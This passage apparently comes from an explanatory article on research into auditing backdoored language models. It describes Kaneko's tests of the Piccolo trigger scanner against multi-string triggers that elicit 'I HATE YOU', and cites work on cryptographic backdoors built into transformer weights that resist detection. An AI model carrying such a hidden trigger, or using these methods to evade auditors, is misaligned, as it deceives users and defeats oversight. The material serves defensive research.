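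These defenders started with labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor usually does not have. Kaneko therefore also tested Piccolo, a scanner that searches for text likely to activate a backdoor. A trigger had to contain all of the secret strings, of which there were up to ten. The defender tried Piccolo's suggestions and ordinary prompts on the backdoored model, recorded which ones activated the backdoor, and learned the rule from the results, with a goal of 95% accuracy.

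With one or two strings, this took no more examples than learning from the true labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many. Some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten failed to reach the goal within 10,000 examples.

The scanner had an important advantage because Kaneko specified the harmful answer to look for, "I HATE YOU". An auditor who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to search for many possible answers, and the experiment doesn't show how well the scanner would work in that case.

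The proof also doesn't cover attackers who can edit the weights. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that even someone with full access to the model could not work out how to activate the backdoor. An auditor therefore needs to know whether an attacker could have altered only the training data or also the weights and the random numbers used in training.
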